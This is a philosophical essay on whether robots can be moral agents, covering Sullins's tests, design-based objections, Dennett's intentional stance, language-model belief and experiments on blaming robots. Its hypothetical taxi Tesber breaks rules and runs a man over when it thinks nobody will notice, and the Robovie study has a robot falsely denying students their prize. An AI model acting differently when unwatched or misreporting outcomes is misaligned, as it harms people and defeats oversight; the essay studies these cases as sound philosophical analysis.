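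Simon rejects the comparison itself. She argues that parents do not choose each of their child's genes, whereas programmers determine all of a robot's possible functions, including any random element. She also cites evidence from twins to show that upbringing does not fully explain what people are like. If one identical twin is depressed, the other has about a 50 percent chance of depression, against about 25 percent for fraternal twins. But people don't choose their genes any more than their upbringing, so the twin studies only add another influence outside our control and don't show that humans are any freer. Her remark about parents is more promising, because it identifies a difference that has nothing to do with determinism, namely that someone decided what the robot would be like and no one did this for the child.

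### Machines that depend on designers and users

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), gives that difference a larger role. She starts from a traditional account of action with five conditions. An agent must have certain mental states, including an intention to act. There must be some outward behaviour, and the mental states must cause it. The behaviour must have an effect, and the effect must be on someone it can help or harm. Johnson thinks computer systems can plausibly meet every condition except the one about mental states.

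Johnson thinks that computers lack, above all, an "intending to act". Suppose that John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, and that each has a gun within reach. John shoots and Jack does not, because only John forms the intention. Johnson traces this difference to their freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. She also considers computer systems that are not deterministic, for which people offer neural networks as an example, but she answers that we cannot know whether such systems are undetermined in the way that humans are. That may be so, but it does not justify her much stronger conclusion that computer systems can never be moral agents, because if we cannot know whether the two kinds of freedom are alike, we also cannot know that they differ.

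Johnson's account of artefacts does not depend on this argument. She holds that artefacts have a kind of intentionality, meaning that they are poised to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. A search engine, for example, is poised to turn typed words into a page of results. Its designers made it that way, and nothing happens until a user types something. An artefact's intentionality therefore depends on that of its designer and its user, and Johnson thinks that all three are involved whenever the artefact does anything.

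Her example is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. Nobody controls the mine when it explodes, and neither its designers nor the soldiers who laid it intended to kill that child. But she thinks it is a mistake to call the mine's behaviour autonomous, because those people's intentions explain why it was there and why it exploded. This seems right, and it shows that a maker can make a decision in advance without knowing when it will apply. The mine's designers decided that it would explode under anything heavy enough, and that rule covers every situation the mine could be in.

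Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better ways of doing so. After a while, its designer may not know exactly how it works. She says this makes no difference, since "it learns as it was programmed to learn", and that people who release such programs are taking risks. She may well be right that the risk is their responsibility. But the program is less like the mine than she suggests, because its designer did not decide which methods it would come to use. A child also learns in ways that human biology makes possible, but we don't think biology has already settled everything the child later decides.

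Something can depend on others and still be an agent. People who rob a bank together are each agents, so Johnson's claim that the designer, the artefact and the user act "as one" doesn't rule out the artefact being an agent. Sullins similarly describes programmers, builders, marketers, users and machines as a community in which a robot can be one moral agent among others. He compares programmers to parents, who influence our moral decisions without being their only cause.

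Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, used this view against Floridi and Sanders. They argued that we should describe computer systems in ways that keep them connected to the people who create and deploy them, and that a level of abstraction that leaves those people out can be dangerous. For example, we can say that an automatic door opens by itself if we describe only the sensor, the motor and the person walking up. When we add the manufacturer and the building's owner to the description, the door opens because they arranged for it to open for anybody who approached.

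The longer description, which includes the designer, is clearly better for deciding whether the door is autonomous. The same is true for robots, since a designer may be the source of their decisions. But even a description that mentions every engineer who worked on a robot does not tell us how much they decided. The door's designer decided everything the door does, but when a robot has to choose which of two patients to help, its designers might have decided very little about that choice.

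### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

Hakli and Mäkelä have developed the design objection in the most detail, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) and *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They noticed that critics usually pick a capacity that robots lack, such as the ability to suffer, and that roboticists then promise to build it into the next generation. So for the sake of argument they grant a robot every such capacity, including consciousness, emotions, and the ability to reflect on its own values and adopt the ones it thinks are best supported by reasons. They argue that the robot might still not be responsible for its actions, because responsibility also depends on how it came to have these capacities.

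Hakli and Mäkelä begin with an analogy between robots and groups such as companies. A company can have attitudes that don't simply follow from those of its members. But the members created it for their own purpose, they chose how it makes decisions, and it can act only through them. Hakli and Mäkelä think this makes it unfair to hold the company morally responsible in its own right. They admit that the argument does not fully apply to robots, because a finished robot, unlike a group, can act without continuous human control. They therefore need some other reason to think that the makers' influence still matters once the robot is finished.

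The philosopher Alfred Mele holds that whether people are autonomous depends partly on how they acquired their values, not only on their current state of mind. He imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Beth is equally talented, but after years of reflection she values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers who secretly erase Beth's competing values and give her Ann's. Beth now works just as hard, enjoys it just as much and fully approves of her life when she reflects on it. Mele says that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although they are now alike in every relevant psychological respect.

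A new robot differs from Beth because it had no earlier values to erase, but Mele's account also covers agents like this. He imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain *pro-attitudes* (values, preferences and the like) already in place. The agent cannot shed them, and nothing in its psychology allows it to bring about conditions in which it could. Mele calls such attitudes compelled, unless the agent arranged the compulsion itself. Hakli and Mäkelä think that a robot's basic goals are compelled in this sense, because engineers installed them and the robot cannot get rid of them. On their view, the goals are therefore not authentically the robot's own, and this undermines its responsibility for what it does because of them.

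Hakli and Mäkelä expect the reply that genes and upbringing program people too. They accept that outside factors may determine a person's character, but they say the kind of determination matters, because brainwashing is manipulation and an ordinary upbringing is not. They describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, grows uncomfortable with killing, gives up nearly all his old values and ends up as a peace activist. They find this believable of a human but doubt that we can even imagine it of a robot.

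This avoids the weakness in Bringsjord's dilemma, but it isn't clear that it rules out autonomy for robots without also ruling it out for people. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent. Evolution could then be a source, and it has given most people an aversion to pain and an attachment to their children that they could not lose if they tried. If an attitude is compelled whenever we did not choose it and cannot lose it, much of what people do rests on compelled attitudes. People can revise many of their other values, as the soldier did, but Hakli and Mäkelä have already granted that the robot can do this too. They need to explain why starting with attitudes that cannot be lost matters more in a robot than in a person. The obvious explanation is that somebody designed the robot, but they say this is not essential.

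Beth's case is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Part of what seems wrong is that the dean took away a way of life she had chosen for good reasons, and building a robot does not do this to it. The argument therefore rests mainly on the case of the devil's creature, about which intuitions are less firm. Hakli and Mäkelä describe their aim cautiously, as diagnosing the common intuition that robots are not moral agents, and do not claim to have settled whether it is true.

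### Design cases and what they would require of a designer

Philosophers of free will have argued at length about people whom somebody designed from the beginning. In the best-known case, also Mele's, a goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the complete state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, so she creates a zygote that she knows will grow into a man, Ernie, whose action will bring the event about. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* compares Ernie with Bernie, who is exactly like him except that his zygote came about in the ordinary way. Many people judge that Ernie is not responsible for what he does, or is less responsible than Bernie.

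In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen uses such design cases to answer Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that a designed agent can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers have replied to the cases in several ways. Gudmunsen holds that every reply allows responsible agents to be designed, though some constrain the designer much more severely than others. The main replies in De Marco and Cyr's survey suggest what these constraints might be.

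Harry Frankfurt's view would demand the least of designers. He holds that people act just as freely wherever the conditions that lead to their choices came from, so Ernie is as responsible as Bernie. A designer would only have to build the right capacities, though that may be very hard. But the view also commits him to saying that Beth is as free as Ann. John Martin Fischer suggests a milder view, that victims of manipulation lack autonomy but can still be responsible, because responsibility does not require autonomy. Hakli and Mäkelä assume that it does, so if Fischer is right, their argument fails even if no robot is ever autonomous in Mele's sense.

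Other philosophers think that Ernie's responsibility is reduced because of how his action is related to Diana. On this view, designers would have to avoid being like Diana, who made Ernie *in order to* get him to do one particular thing and knew that he would do it. A company that builds a care robot to look after whoever needs it has a much vaguer aim and can't foresee most of what the robot will do, but it is hard to say how vague the aim has to be. The view also has a well-known difficulty, which De Marco and Cyr illustrate with the case of Natalie. An electromagnetic storm passes over her house while she sleeps and turns her from a gentle person into a killer. If she isn't responsible for the murder she then commits, the reason cannot be that somebody manipulated her.

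On another group of views, manipulation undermines responsibility when it bypasses a person's own capacities for control. This happened to Beth, but Ernie had no capacities for Diana to bypass, so on these views he is as responsible as anybody else in his world. Designers could likewise give a new robot any values they liked without undermining its responsibility. But if a robot could already reflect on its values, a software update that replaced them overnight would do to it what the brainwashers did to Beth, and might leave it less responsible than it was when it left the factory.

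Incompatibilists think that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, and some of them use the case of Ernie to argue for this. They would set the most demanding requirements for a designer. Those who also think that people are sometimes responsible would require a robot to have real alternatives when it decides, and a random number generator of the kind Bringsjord considered would not be enough. Indeterminism in the right place may not be enough either. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman called Paru, whose manipulators leave open whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. Many people would still not hold her responsible for the killing.

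Sullins's position is closest to Frankfurt's, since his tests concern what a robot does now, not how it came to be that way. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) was less optimistic about design, arguing that designed systems generally lack autonomy, although some kinds of design might avoid the problem. The thesis argued that the most promising way to get an artificial moral agent was to let one evolve. An evolved machine would have no designer like Diana, but it would not satisfy Hakli and Mäkelä, since it too might have basic drives that it never chose and cannot shed.

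### Does training make a difference?

Engineers now often train robots instead of writing rules for everything they do, but Hakli and Mäkelä argue that the objection from programming still applies. A robot needs some objective before it can learn anything, they say, and people have to supply it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is a reward function that scores its behaviour. They treat this function as a pro-attitude that the robot cannot shed, so whatever the robot learns from it has a compelled origin.

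Altehenger, Menges and Schulte (2024), in *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy*, describe a useful test case, an imaginary self-driving taxi called Tesber. Its main goal on the road is to maximise profit. It has learned that obeying traffic rules usually helps, but that breaking them is more efficient when nobody is watching. One night it finds a man lying in a narrow lane. It cannot drive round him, stopping or turning back would take time, and its passengers are deep in conversation. Tesber concludes that nobody will find out and runs him over.

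A second taxi might behave in exactly the same way because an engineer wrote a rule telling it to drive over people in the road if there are no witnesses. The engineer made that decision, and the taxi carried it out, much as the landmine carried out its designer's decision. In Tesber's case, nobody had decided that the taxi should run anyone over. Its makers chose the goal and left it to work out the rest. Training therefore matters to the autonomy test, because it can leave open morally important decisions that a written rule would have settled.

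But training does not always leave them open. If the engineers had rewarded Tesber for hitting pedestrians thousands of times until it did so reliably, they would have settled the matter as firmly as if they had written the rule. Some hand-written programs also leave a great deal open. A chess program can follow rules its author understands perfectly and still find moves the author would never have thought of. It is therefore more useful to ask how much the makers settled, whether by writing code or by choosing examples and rewards.

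Hakli and Mäkelä's point about the reward function also needs some revision, because engineers commonly use a reward function to adjust a system during training and then stop using it. If Tesber's makers did this, the taxi would have habits that earned high scores in training, and it might keep speeding through empty streets even after speeding had begun to lose money. Its real pro-attitudes would be the ones training had produced, which might not include a desire for profit. So it is wrong to assume that a trained robot's deepest values must be the ones its makers wrote down. The argument about compelled attitudes still holds, because Tesber would not have chosen its attitudes and perhaps could not shed them.

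Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber is blameworthy in one important sense. They compare it with Travis, a human driver who does the same thing for the same reason, and argue that both show a lack of good will because neither cares about doing right. This comparison does not depend on how Travis or Tesber came to be indifferent. By blame they mean only judging the agent badly and disapproving of what it did, which does not imply that the agent deserves punishment. Someone could therefore agree with Hakli and Mäkelä that Tesber's values are not authentically its own and still call it ruthless.

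To apply Sullins's first test, an assessor has to find out what the makers had already decided about the act in question, but does not have to settle what free will is. Design documents, training data and test results would help. Suppose the company's own tests had shown that Tesber ran people over when nobody was looking, and the company had put it on the road anyway. The taxi's software would be the same, but it would be much harder to attribute the decision to the taxi rather than the company.

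## Can the robot's behaviour be explained only by its intentions?

If a decision belongs to the robot and not to its operators or makers, the next question is whether the robot meant to do good or harm. Sullins accepts apparent intentions as enough, provided that an observer is "forced to rely on" folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by what they believe, want and intend. The test in his article's abstract seems stricter, because there the observer must be able to explain the behaviour *only* by ascribing an intention to do good or harm.

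Sullins offers no theory of when folk psychology is the right way to explain a machine, but Daniel Dennett spent much of his career developing one. Dennett's theory is the best available support for the intentionality test, although it does not show that we are "forced" to use folk psychology.

In philosophy, "intentionality" usually means aboutness. The belief that a pan is hot has intentionality because it is about the pan. Dennett at first spelled the word with a capital I to distinguish it from intending to do something. Someone who intends to move a pan must have some thought about it, but they can also think about the pan without intending to do anything.

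### Three ways to predict a robot

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, with a chess computer as the main example. From the *physical stance*, we work out what will happen from its physical state and the laws of nature. From the *design stance*, we ignore its physical state and assume that it will behave as designed. From the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent and ask what such an agent would do.

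*True Believers* (1981), later a chapter of Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), explains how to use the intentional stance. We first decide to treat the thing as rational. Then we work out what it ought to believe, which is roughly every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available to it. We work out what it ought to want in a similar way, from its needs and its purpose. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever would best satisfy those desires if those beliefs were true. To attribute a false belief to it, we need a special explanation of how the error arose.

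Suppose a household robot is washing up when a toddler wanders into the kitchen. A pan of hot soup is near the edge of the worktop. The robot puts down a plate, crosses the room and pushes the pan back against the wall. The table compares ways someone might have predicted this.

| Stance | What the predictor needs to know | What it predicts | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of every motor, circuit and battery cell | The exact path of the arm | Never in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation |
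| Design | The program, or what training has made the robot do | The robot moves hot pans away from the edge when it detects a small person | When a part breaks, or the predictor has the design wrong |
| Intentional | That the robot can see the pan and the child, and wants the child to be safe | The robot gets the pan out of reach somehow | When the robot is less rational than the predictor assumed |

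Predicting the robot's behaviour from its intentions takes almost no effort, and the method extends to cases that nobody has seen yet. If the robot wants the child to be safe, we can expect it to move a kettle too, and to call a parent if its hands are full. But these are also the predictions most likely to fail. If the robot has only a rule about pans, it will ignore the kettle, as anyone who had read the rule would have known. The design stance might also predict, correctly, that the robot will protect a large doll. We need the physical stance to predict that the robot will freeze halfway across the room because water has got into a joint.

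In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett ranks the physical stance as the most reliable, followed by the design stance and then the intentional stance. When their predictions conflict, the one from the more reliable stance prevails. However, the more reliable stances usually require far more computation, and their methods are harder to apply to other systems, so people choose a stance according to what they are doing. In Dennett's example, someone playing against a chess computer uses the intentional stance, someone redesigning it uses the design stance, and someone repairing it uses the physical stance. He thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance. This is even more likely to be true of a trained robot, because its engineers may not be able to write down any rule it follows.

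### Why Dennett thinks the pattern is real

If successful prediction were enough for something to have beliefs and desires, even a lectern might seem to have them. Dennett himself considers this example. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, we will correctly predict that it won't move. He rules the lectern out because the stance gives us no predictive power we lacked before. We already knew that lecterns stay put, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit.

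The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a harder objection. If Martians were clever enough to predict everything humans do from physics alone, they would not need to attribute beliefs and desires to us, just as an engineer does not need to attribute them to a thermostat. So perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers who cannot predict our behaviour without attributing beliefs to us.

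Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. They could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares in General Motors, but they would not see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a Martian and a human overhearing one side of a phone call. A woman learns that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle in it. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating what happens at every junction on the way, and he would find the human's success baffling.

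On this view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. This choice can make beliefs sound like a matter of taste, and *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* reports that critics have attacked the idea of a freely chosen stance, "often intemperately". In *Real Patterns*, Dennett makes the view more precise. He says that data contain a real pattern if they can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item.

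For example, a picture can be made of 900 dots, each black or white. Listing the dots takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular stripes, a short rule can replace the list. If ten dots break the rule, identifying each one takes about ten bits, so the exceptions add about 100 bits and the whole description is still far shorter than the list. The stripes are a real pattern because they allow this shorter description, whether or not anybody notices them.

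Dennett then applies this to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. Mathematicians have proved that such cells can form a general-purpose computer, which could therefore play chess. We could predict its next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps, or by recognising that it is playing chess and working out the best move. The second method may sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but it saves an enormous amount of work. Dennett thinks we save at least as much work when we predict that a person will duck if somebody throws a brick at them.

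The kitchen robot's motor commands would also fill a very long log. If we can predict much of what happens in many such logs by assuming that the robot wants the child to be safe, Dennett would say that this assumption describes something real. But he doesn't think there is always a single correct description. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, with different theories of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well over the years, but they make different mistakes and differ on one momentous decision. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which theory describes her real beliefs.

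A moral test could fail to identify a robot's intention if more than one intention fits its behaviour. One assessor might say that the robot wants the child to be safe, and another that it wants to please the parents. The two descriptions might fit almost everything the robot does and differ only in what they predict in the case that matters most, such as when the parents are the danger. If nothing in the robot's behaviour favours either description, the assessor should report that its intention is undetermined rather than choose the kinder description.

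### Forced for whom?

Dennett calls the decision to adopt the intentional stance pragmatic, and never says that anyone is forced to make it. He remarks that an opponent can always refuse to adopt the stance towards a chess computer "and accept its checkmates". Sullins requires the observer to be forced to adopt it, but does not say who the observer is or how much they know. This matters because engineers could always, in principle, explain a machine at the design level, even if nobody has yet done so.

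On a strict reading, the robot passes only if nobody could explain its behaviour without mentioning intentions, however much they knew. No machine would pass, because a complete account of its program and circuits could always explain its behaviour instead. Humans would fail too, since Nozick's Martians could explain everything we do without mentioning intentions. Sullins can hardly accept this reading, because he objects to holding robots to standards that humans cannot be shown to meet.

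The test is far too easy to pass if we read it loosely, as requiring only that an ordinary onlooker find it natural to speak of intentions. People say that a thermostat turned off the boiler because it thought the room was warm enough. Dennett reports that an electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, and sometimes gets tricked into taking another.

Sullins adds two helpful conditions. The behaviour must be complex, which presumably excludes thermostats, although he gives no measure of complexity. The apparent intention must also be to do good or harm, which excludes most chess programs, since capturing a rook harms nobody. But a car that brakes automatically for cyclists has complicated software and protects people. A passenger who has never heard of automatic braking might see no explanation except that the car was trying not to hurt anyone.

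The loose reading also makes moral agency depend on the observer's ignorance. The same car would count as a moral agent to a passenger but not to the engineer who designed its brakes. A manufacturer could help its robots pass the test by keeping their software secret, and the robots could lose their status when somebody published the manual. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable for something to be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Sullins might reply that the passenger's level of abstraction is the reasonable one. But the question is why the car braked, so a reasonable level has to include the cause of the braking.

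Dennett's answer to Nozick suggests a better reading, in which an observer has to speak of intentions if leaving them out would mean missing a regularity in the behaviour, even if the observer knows exactly how the machine works. Publishing the manual would then make no difference, because the regularity would still be there.

An assessor could test this by asking the engineers for the shortest description of what the robot does that doesn't mention what it believes or wants. The assessor would then check whether a description of its intentions predicts new cases better, or equally well with much less effort. For the thermostat, "it switches the boiler off at 20 degrees" already predicts everything. For the car, "it brakes when something is in its path" does nearly as well. A kitchen robot with a rule about pans also fails the test, because the rule is enough to predict what it does.

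But suppose the robot also unplugs the iron, shuts the balcony door and, when its arm is broken, shouts for a parent. A list of rules describing this behaviour would be long and would probably leave out whatever the robot does next. "It is trying to keep the child safe" is short and covers all these cases. So what matters is whether the robot uses many different means to the same end and changes them when one fails. Complexity alone is not enough, since a badly written thermostat program could be complex too.

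*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly argues that, if we take Dennett's criterion seriously, finding it useful to ascribe agency to AI systems, and perhaps impossible to explain them without doing so, is at least good evidence that they are intentional agents. This is more cautious than Dennett's own claim that being a believer is nothing more than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

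Even on the better reading, the test has no sharp cutoff. Dennett describes adding senses, knowledge and abilities to a thermostat one at a time, and sees "no magic moment" at which it begins to represent the world. An assessor therefore has to decide how much an intentional description must add to the explanation of the robot's behaviour before the robot passes, and should decide this before seeing the results.

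### Acting on purpose and meaning to do harm

A good chess program would count as acting on purpose under this reading, because its endlessly varied moves all serve one end. This seems right, but it doesn't make the program's purposes morally good or bad. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (1996), Dennett considers Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had just won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He says that Deep Blue, not its designer, found the winning attack, and that its purposes were obvious in retrospect. But we have nothing to blame it for, because a machine that can only play chess has no opportunity to do wrong, even by cheating.

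Harm can also occur without any purpose. Dennett cites a 1981 newspaper report that a malfunctioning robotic arm in a Japanese factory pushed a repairman against a milling machine and crushed him to death. We can explain his death without supposing that the arm was trying to hurt him.

Sullins combines purpose and harm in two ways that can give different results. He first asks for an intention "to do good or harm", but in the next sentence he asks only for an action that is harmful or beneficial and seems deliberate. Tesber, the imaginary taxi that ran over a man in the road to save time, fails the first version of the test because it was not trying to hurt him, and an empty lane would have suited its purpose just as well. It passes the second because it drove on deliberately and this harmed him.

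The second version is better, because indifference to a harm that one knows about can be as bad as malice. The legal definition of a guilty mind that Dennett quotes also covers states of belief as well as purposes. But the second version is too broad. If a robot vacuum deliberately cleans under the bed and kills an escaped hamster that its sensors can't detect, we learn nothing about its morals. We should also require that the best intentional description of the robot includes a belief that the harm or benefit would occur. Tesber had detected the man, whereas the vacuum had no information about the hamster.

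Showing that a purpose is good can be harder. The kitchen robot might be aiming to keep the child safe, or only to keep small people a metre away from hot objects. Either aim explains why it moved the pan, but a robot with the second aim might just as readily shut the child in a cupboard. The assessor therefore needs to test the robot in situations where the two aims would lead to different actions.

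A robot that acts on purpose and knowingly helps or harms people is not necessarily a moral agent. Spiegel (2024) explains in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* that Dennett considers being an intentional system necessary but not sufficient for being a moral agent. Spiegel compares artificial agents with infants and complex animals, which have intentions but no moral responsibility. Dennett also requires higher-order intentionality, which is closely connected with whether a robot can grasp that it has a duty.

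### Is the robot's intentionality borrowed?

Someone could accept all these predictions and still deny that the robot has any beliefs or intentions of its own. The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. The shopper's thought about milk seems different because it doesn't need anybody to interpret it. Philosophers call this kind of intentionality *original* or *intrinsic*. John Searle held that computers have at most the derived kind.

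Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains and Programs* that human intentionality is a product of the brain's causal features, and that running a program is never enough to produce it. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese carrying out a program by hand, by following written instructions for answering Chinese questions. The person could give good answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded from this that understanding Chinese cannot consist in running the program.

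Dennett replied that humans, like computers, have no original intentionality. As Nanay (2006) recounts in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines?*, Dennett held that natural selection designed us as survival machines for our genes, and that our intentionality derives from that process just as a robot's derives from its engineers. On this view, a shopping list in the head, like one on paper, gets its meaning from the part it plays in some larger scheme of purposes. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett said he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed this as too radical, since he thought the biology behind it was uncontested.

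Nanay thinks the biology is more controversial than this. Our intentionality can derive from natural selection only if selection helps to explain why we have it. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober argues that selection cannot explain why an organism has a trait, because selection only eliminates. A cat has sharp teeth because a mutation produced them in an ancestor and the cat inherited them, not because its blunt-toothed relatives died. Karen Neander replies that selection does help to explain such traits when it is cumulative, so that each generation builds on earlier changes. Nanay argues that Dennett has to take a side in this dispute.

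Even if Dennett is right about evolution, his reply only shows that humans are more like robots. It gives us no reason to think that a robot has more intentionality than a shopping list, whose intentionality is also derived. His discussion of the thermostat in *True Believers* is more helpful. A simple thermostat's internal state is about the temperature only because somebody connected it to a thermometer and a boiler. If they connected it to a water tank, the same state would be about the water level. But suppose the thermostat could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and buy its own fuel. Dennett argues that we could no longer give it a different job without changing its internal organisation, so its states would be about heating this room in a much stronger sense.

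The kitchen robot is closer to this improved thermostat than to a shopping list. Its estimate of the pan's position changes when the pan moves, guides the robot's hand, and would be useless for controlling a water tank. Searle thought that adding sensors and limbs would only give the program more symbols to manipulate. But it is hard to say what more the estimate would need in order to be about the pan, unless we already assume that only something like a brain can have states that are about things.

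Searle's objection challenges the importance of passing the intentionality test, not whether a robot passes it. He also recognised *as-if* intentionality, which we ascribe when we say that a thermostat perceives a change in temperature but don't mean it literally. Sullins accepts intentions that are merely apparent, so as-if intentionality would be enough for a robot to pass.

### Do language models have beliefs and intentions?

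Language models can now control robots, so these questions also apply to the models. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which combine a language model with beliefs, plans and other information stored as ordinary sentences. It argues that a wide range of theories imply that such systems can have beliefs and desires. Some of these theories require internal representations that play the right role, and a language agent's stored sentences seem to do so. Others are based on how the system is disposed to behave and reason. Suppose the kitchen robot checks the worktop because its memory contains a note that the toddler is awake. On most of these theories, the note could be part of a belief.

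*AI Wellbeing* identifies one main exception, psychofunctionalism, which defines mental states by their roles in scientific psychology. A psychofunctionalist may deny that language agents have beliefs because their internal workings are so unlike ours. This disagreement is about what a belief is, so knowing everything about the machine would not settle it.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues the opposite. It claims that to mean something by a word, a speaker often needs a specific intention to refer to one thing and not another, and that language models cannot have such intentions. In its example, Lucy has a concept of the mathematician Peano, and when she learns that he was Italian, she adds this to a mental file about him. The paper argues that language models cannot store information in explicit beliefs like Lucy's, because they cannot acquire concepts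 from their training data.

Philosophers dispute this too. The same paper reports that Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument that models can or cannot have "lightweight" intentions, such as a general intention to speak a certain language. It is also uncertain how far an argument about training data applies to a robot that can look at a pan and pick it up.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) shows why we should distinguish being about something from intending something. It discusses Grindrod's argument, based on Ruth Millikan's theory of language, that a language model's words really are about things. On Millikan's theory, words have intentionality if they do their job through a mapping between words and the world, and Grindrod thinks that language models exploit such a mapping. The paper replies that, even if this is true, it does not show that the model performs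 the mapping intentionally or has any mental states. It concludes that there is no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality we ascribe to them.

The most serious difficulty for Sullins's test is practical. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that the intentional stance is often useful for language models, but says it can be much harder to apply to them than to humans or animals. What a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. *Can AI systems have free will?* also mentions that models may give inconsistent answers to different users, but suggests that whether AI systems have stable beliefs is largely an empirical question.

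On Dennett's account, this instability would be direct evidence against ascribing the belief or desire. Suppose the kitchen robot moves the pan on Monday but leaves it on Tuesday because somebody mentions that they are filming a comedy. "It wants the child to be safe" would be a poor description of the robot, since it fails whenever the wording changes. "It acts out whatever scene people describe to it" might predict much more of the robot's behaviour. To find out, an assessor should keep the danger the same, vary who speaks to the robot and what they say, and count how often each description predicts correctly.

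Another approach is to look inside the model. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about interpreting a system's internal mechanisms in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. This could be more informative than asking a model why it did something. Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman, whose 2023 work the paper cites, found that models' written explanations of their answers can misrepresent what produced those answers.

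Interpretability evidence alone does not settle the matter, however. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that, from the intentional stance, an explicit internal representation is perhaps sufficient for a belief but not necessary. Similarly, Dennett thought it was beyond serious doubt that there is a real pattern in what people do, but he considered it a promising hypothesis that a matching pattern in their brains produces it.

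Whether such evidence counts for or against the robot depends on what "forced" means. Suppose researchers find a state in the robot's model that is active whenever a child is in danger. On the strict reading, this counts against the robot, because the engineers now have a better explanation that doesn't mention intentions. But if beliefs and desires must be structures in the head, as the philosopher Jerry Fodor thought, it could be some of the best evidence that the robot has them.

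If being forced to explain the robot's behaviour by its intentions means that we would otherwise miss a regularity, the researchers need to find out what the internal state does. They could suppress it and watch the robot in many different situations. If the robot stops moving pans, unplugging irons and calling for parents, but still washes up normally, that one state probably helps to produce the whole pattern we describe as wanting the child to be safe. If the robot stops moving pans but still unplugs irons and calls for parents, the state is probably just a rule about pans.

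## How people in experiments judge robots' intentions and blame

Sullins's tests of intentionality and responsibility both depend on how an observer makes sense of a robot's behaviour. Experiments by psychologists and experimental philosophers have since shown how readily people ascribe intentions and blame to machines, and what influences those judgements, but they can't settle whether any robot is a moral agent.

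### Mechanical and mental explanations of iCub

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, built a questionnaire around the humanoid robot iCub. They showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short scenes, each in three photographs. Participants used a slider to rate each scene from 0, for a wholly mechanical explanation such as a malfunction, to 100, for a wholly mental one such as curiosity.

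The average score was 40.73, a little on the mechanical side, but scores varied widely between scenes and between people. One scene averaged 10 and another 78, although both showed the same robot. Of the 89 people who were unfamiliar with robots, 62 had an average below 50 and 27 had one above it. They also tended to push the slider towards one end instead of leaving it near the middle.

Marchesi and colleagues conclude that people sometimes adopt the intentional stance towards a humanoid. This seems right, though their main statistical test is easy to pass, since it checks only whether the average is above zero. The scene that averaged 78 is better evidence. But participants had to choose between two explanations that the researchers had written. Preferring "it was curious" to "it was calibrating" does not show that no other explanation would work, which Sullins's test seems to require.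 The scenes also show iCub grasping, pointing and looking at things, so we learn little from them about intentions to do good or harm. There is no human comparison either, because when the researchers tried one, people found it very strange to consider mechanical explanations of a person.

People differ in how readily they see a robot as intentional, which complicates any test that relies on "the observer". If an assessor happened to recruit only from the 27, the same robot would look much more intentional. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, developed and validated a task that measures this tendency. An assessor could use it to check a panel before showing them the robot.

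### Robovie and the missing twenty dollars

Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?*, studied people whom a robot had just treated unfairly. Each of 40 undergraduates spent 15 minutes with a humanoid called Robovie, which shook hands, made small talk and taught them about a bonsai tree. It then ran a scavenger hunt with a $20 prize for finding seven items in two minutes. The game was easy enough for everyone to win, but Robovie always said the student had found only five. According to *Time*, when students objected, Robovie gave replies such as "I'm sorry, but I never make mistakes like that."

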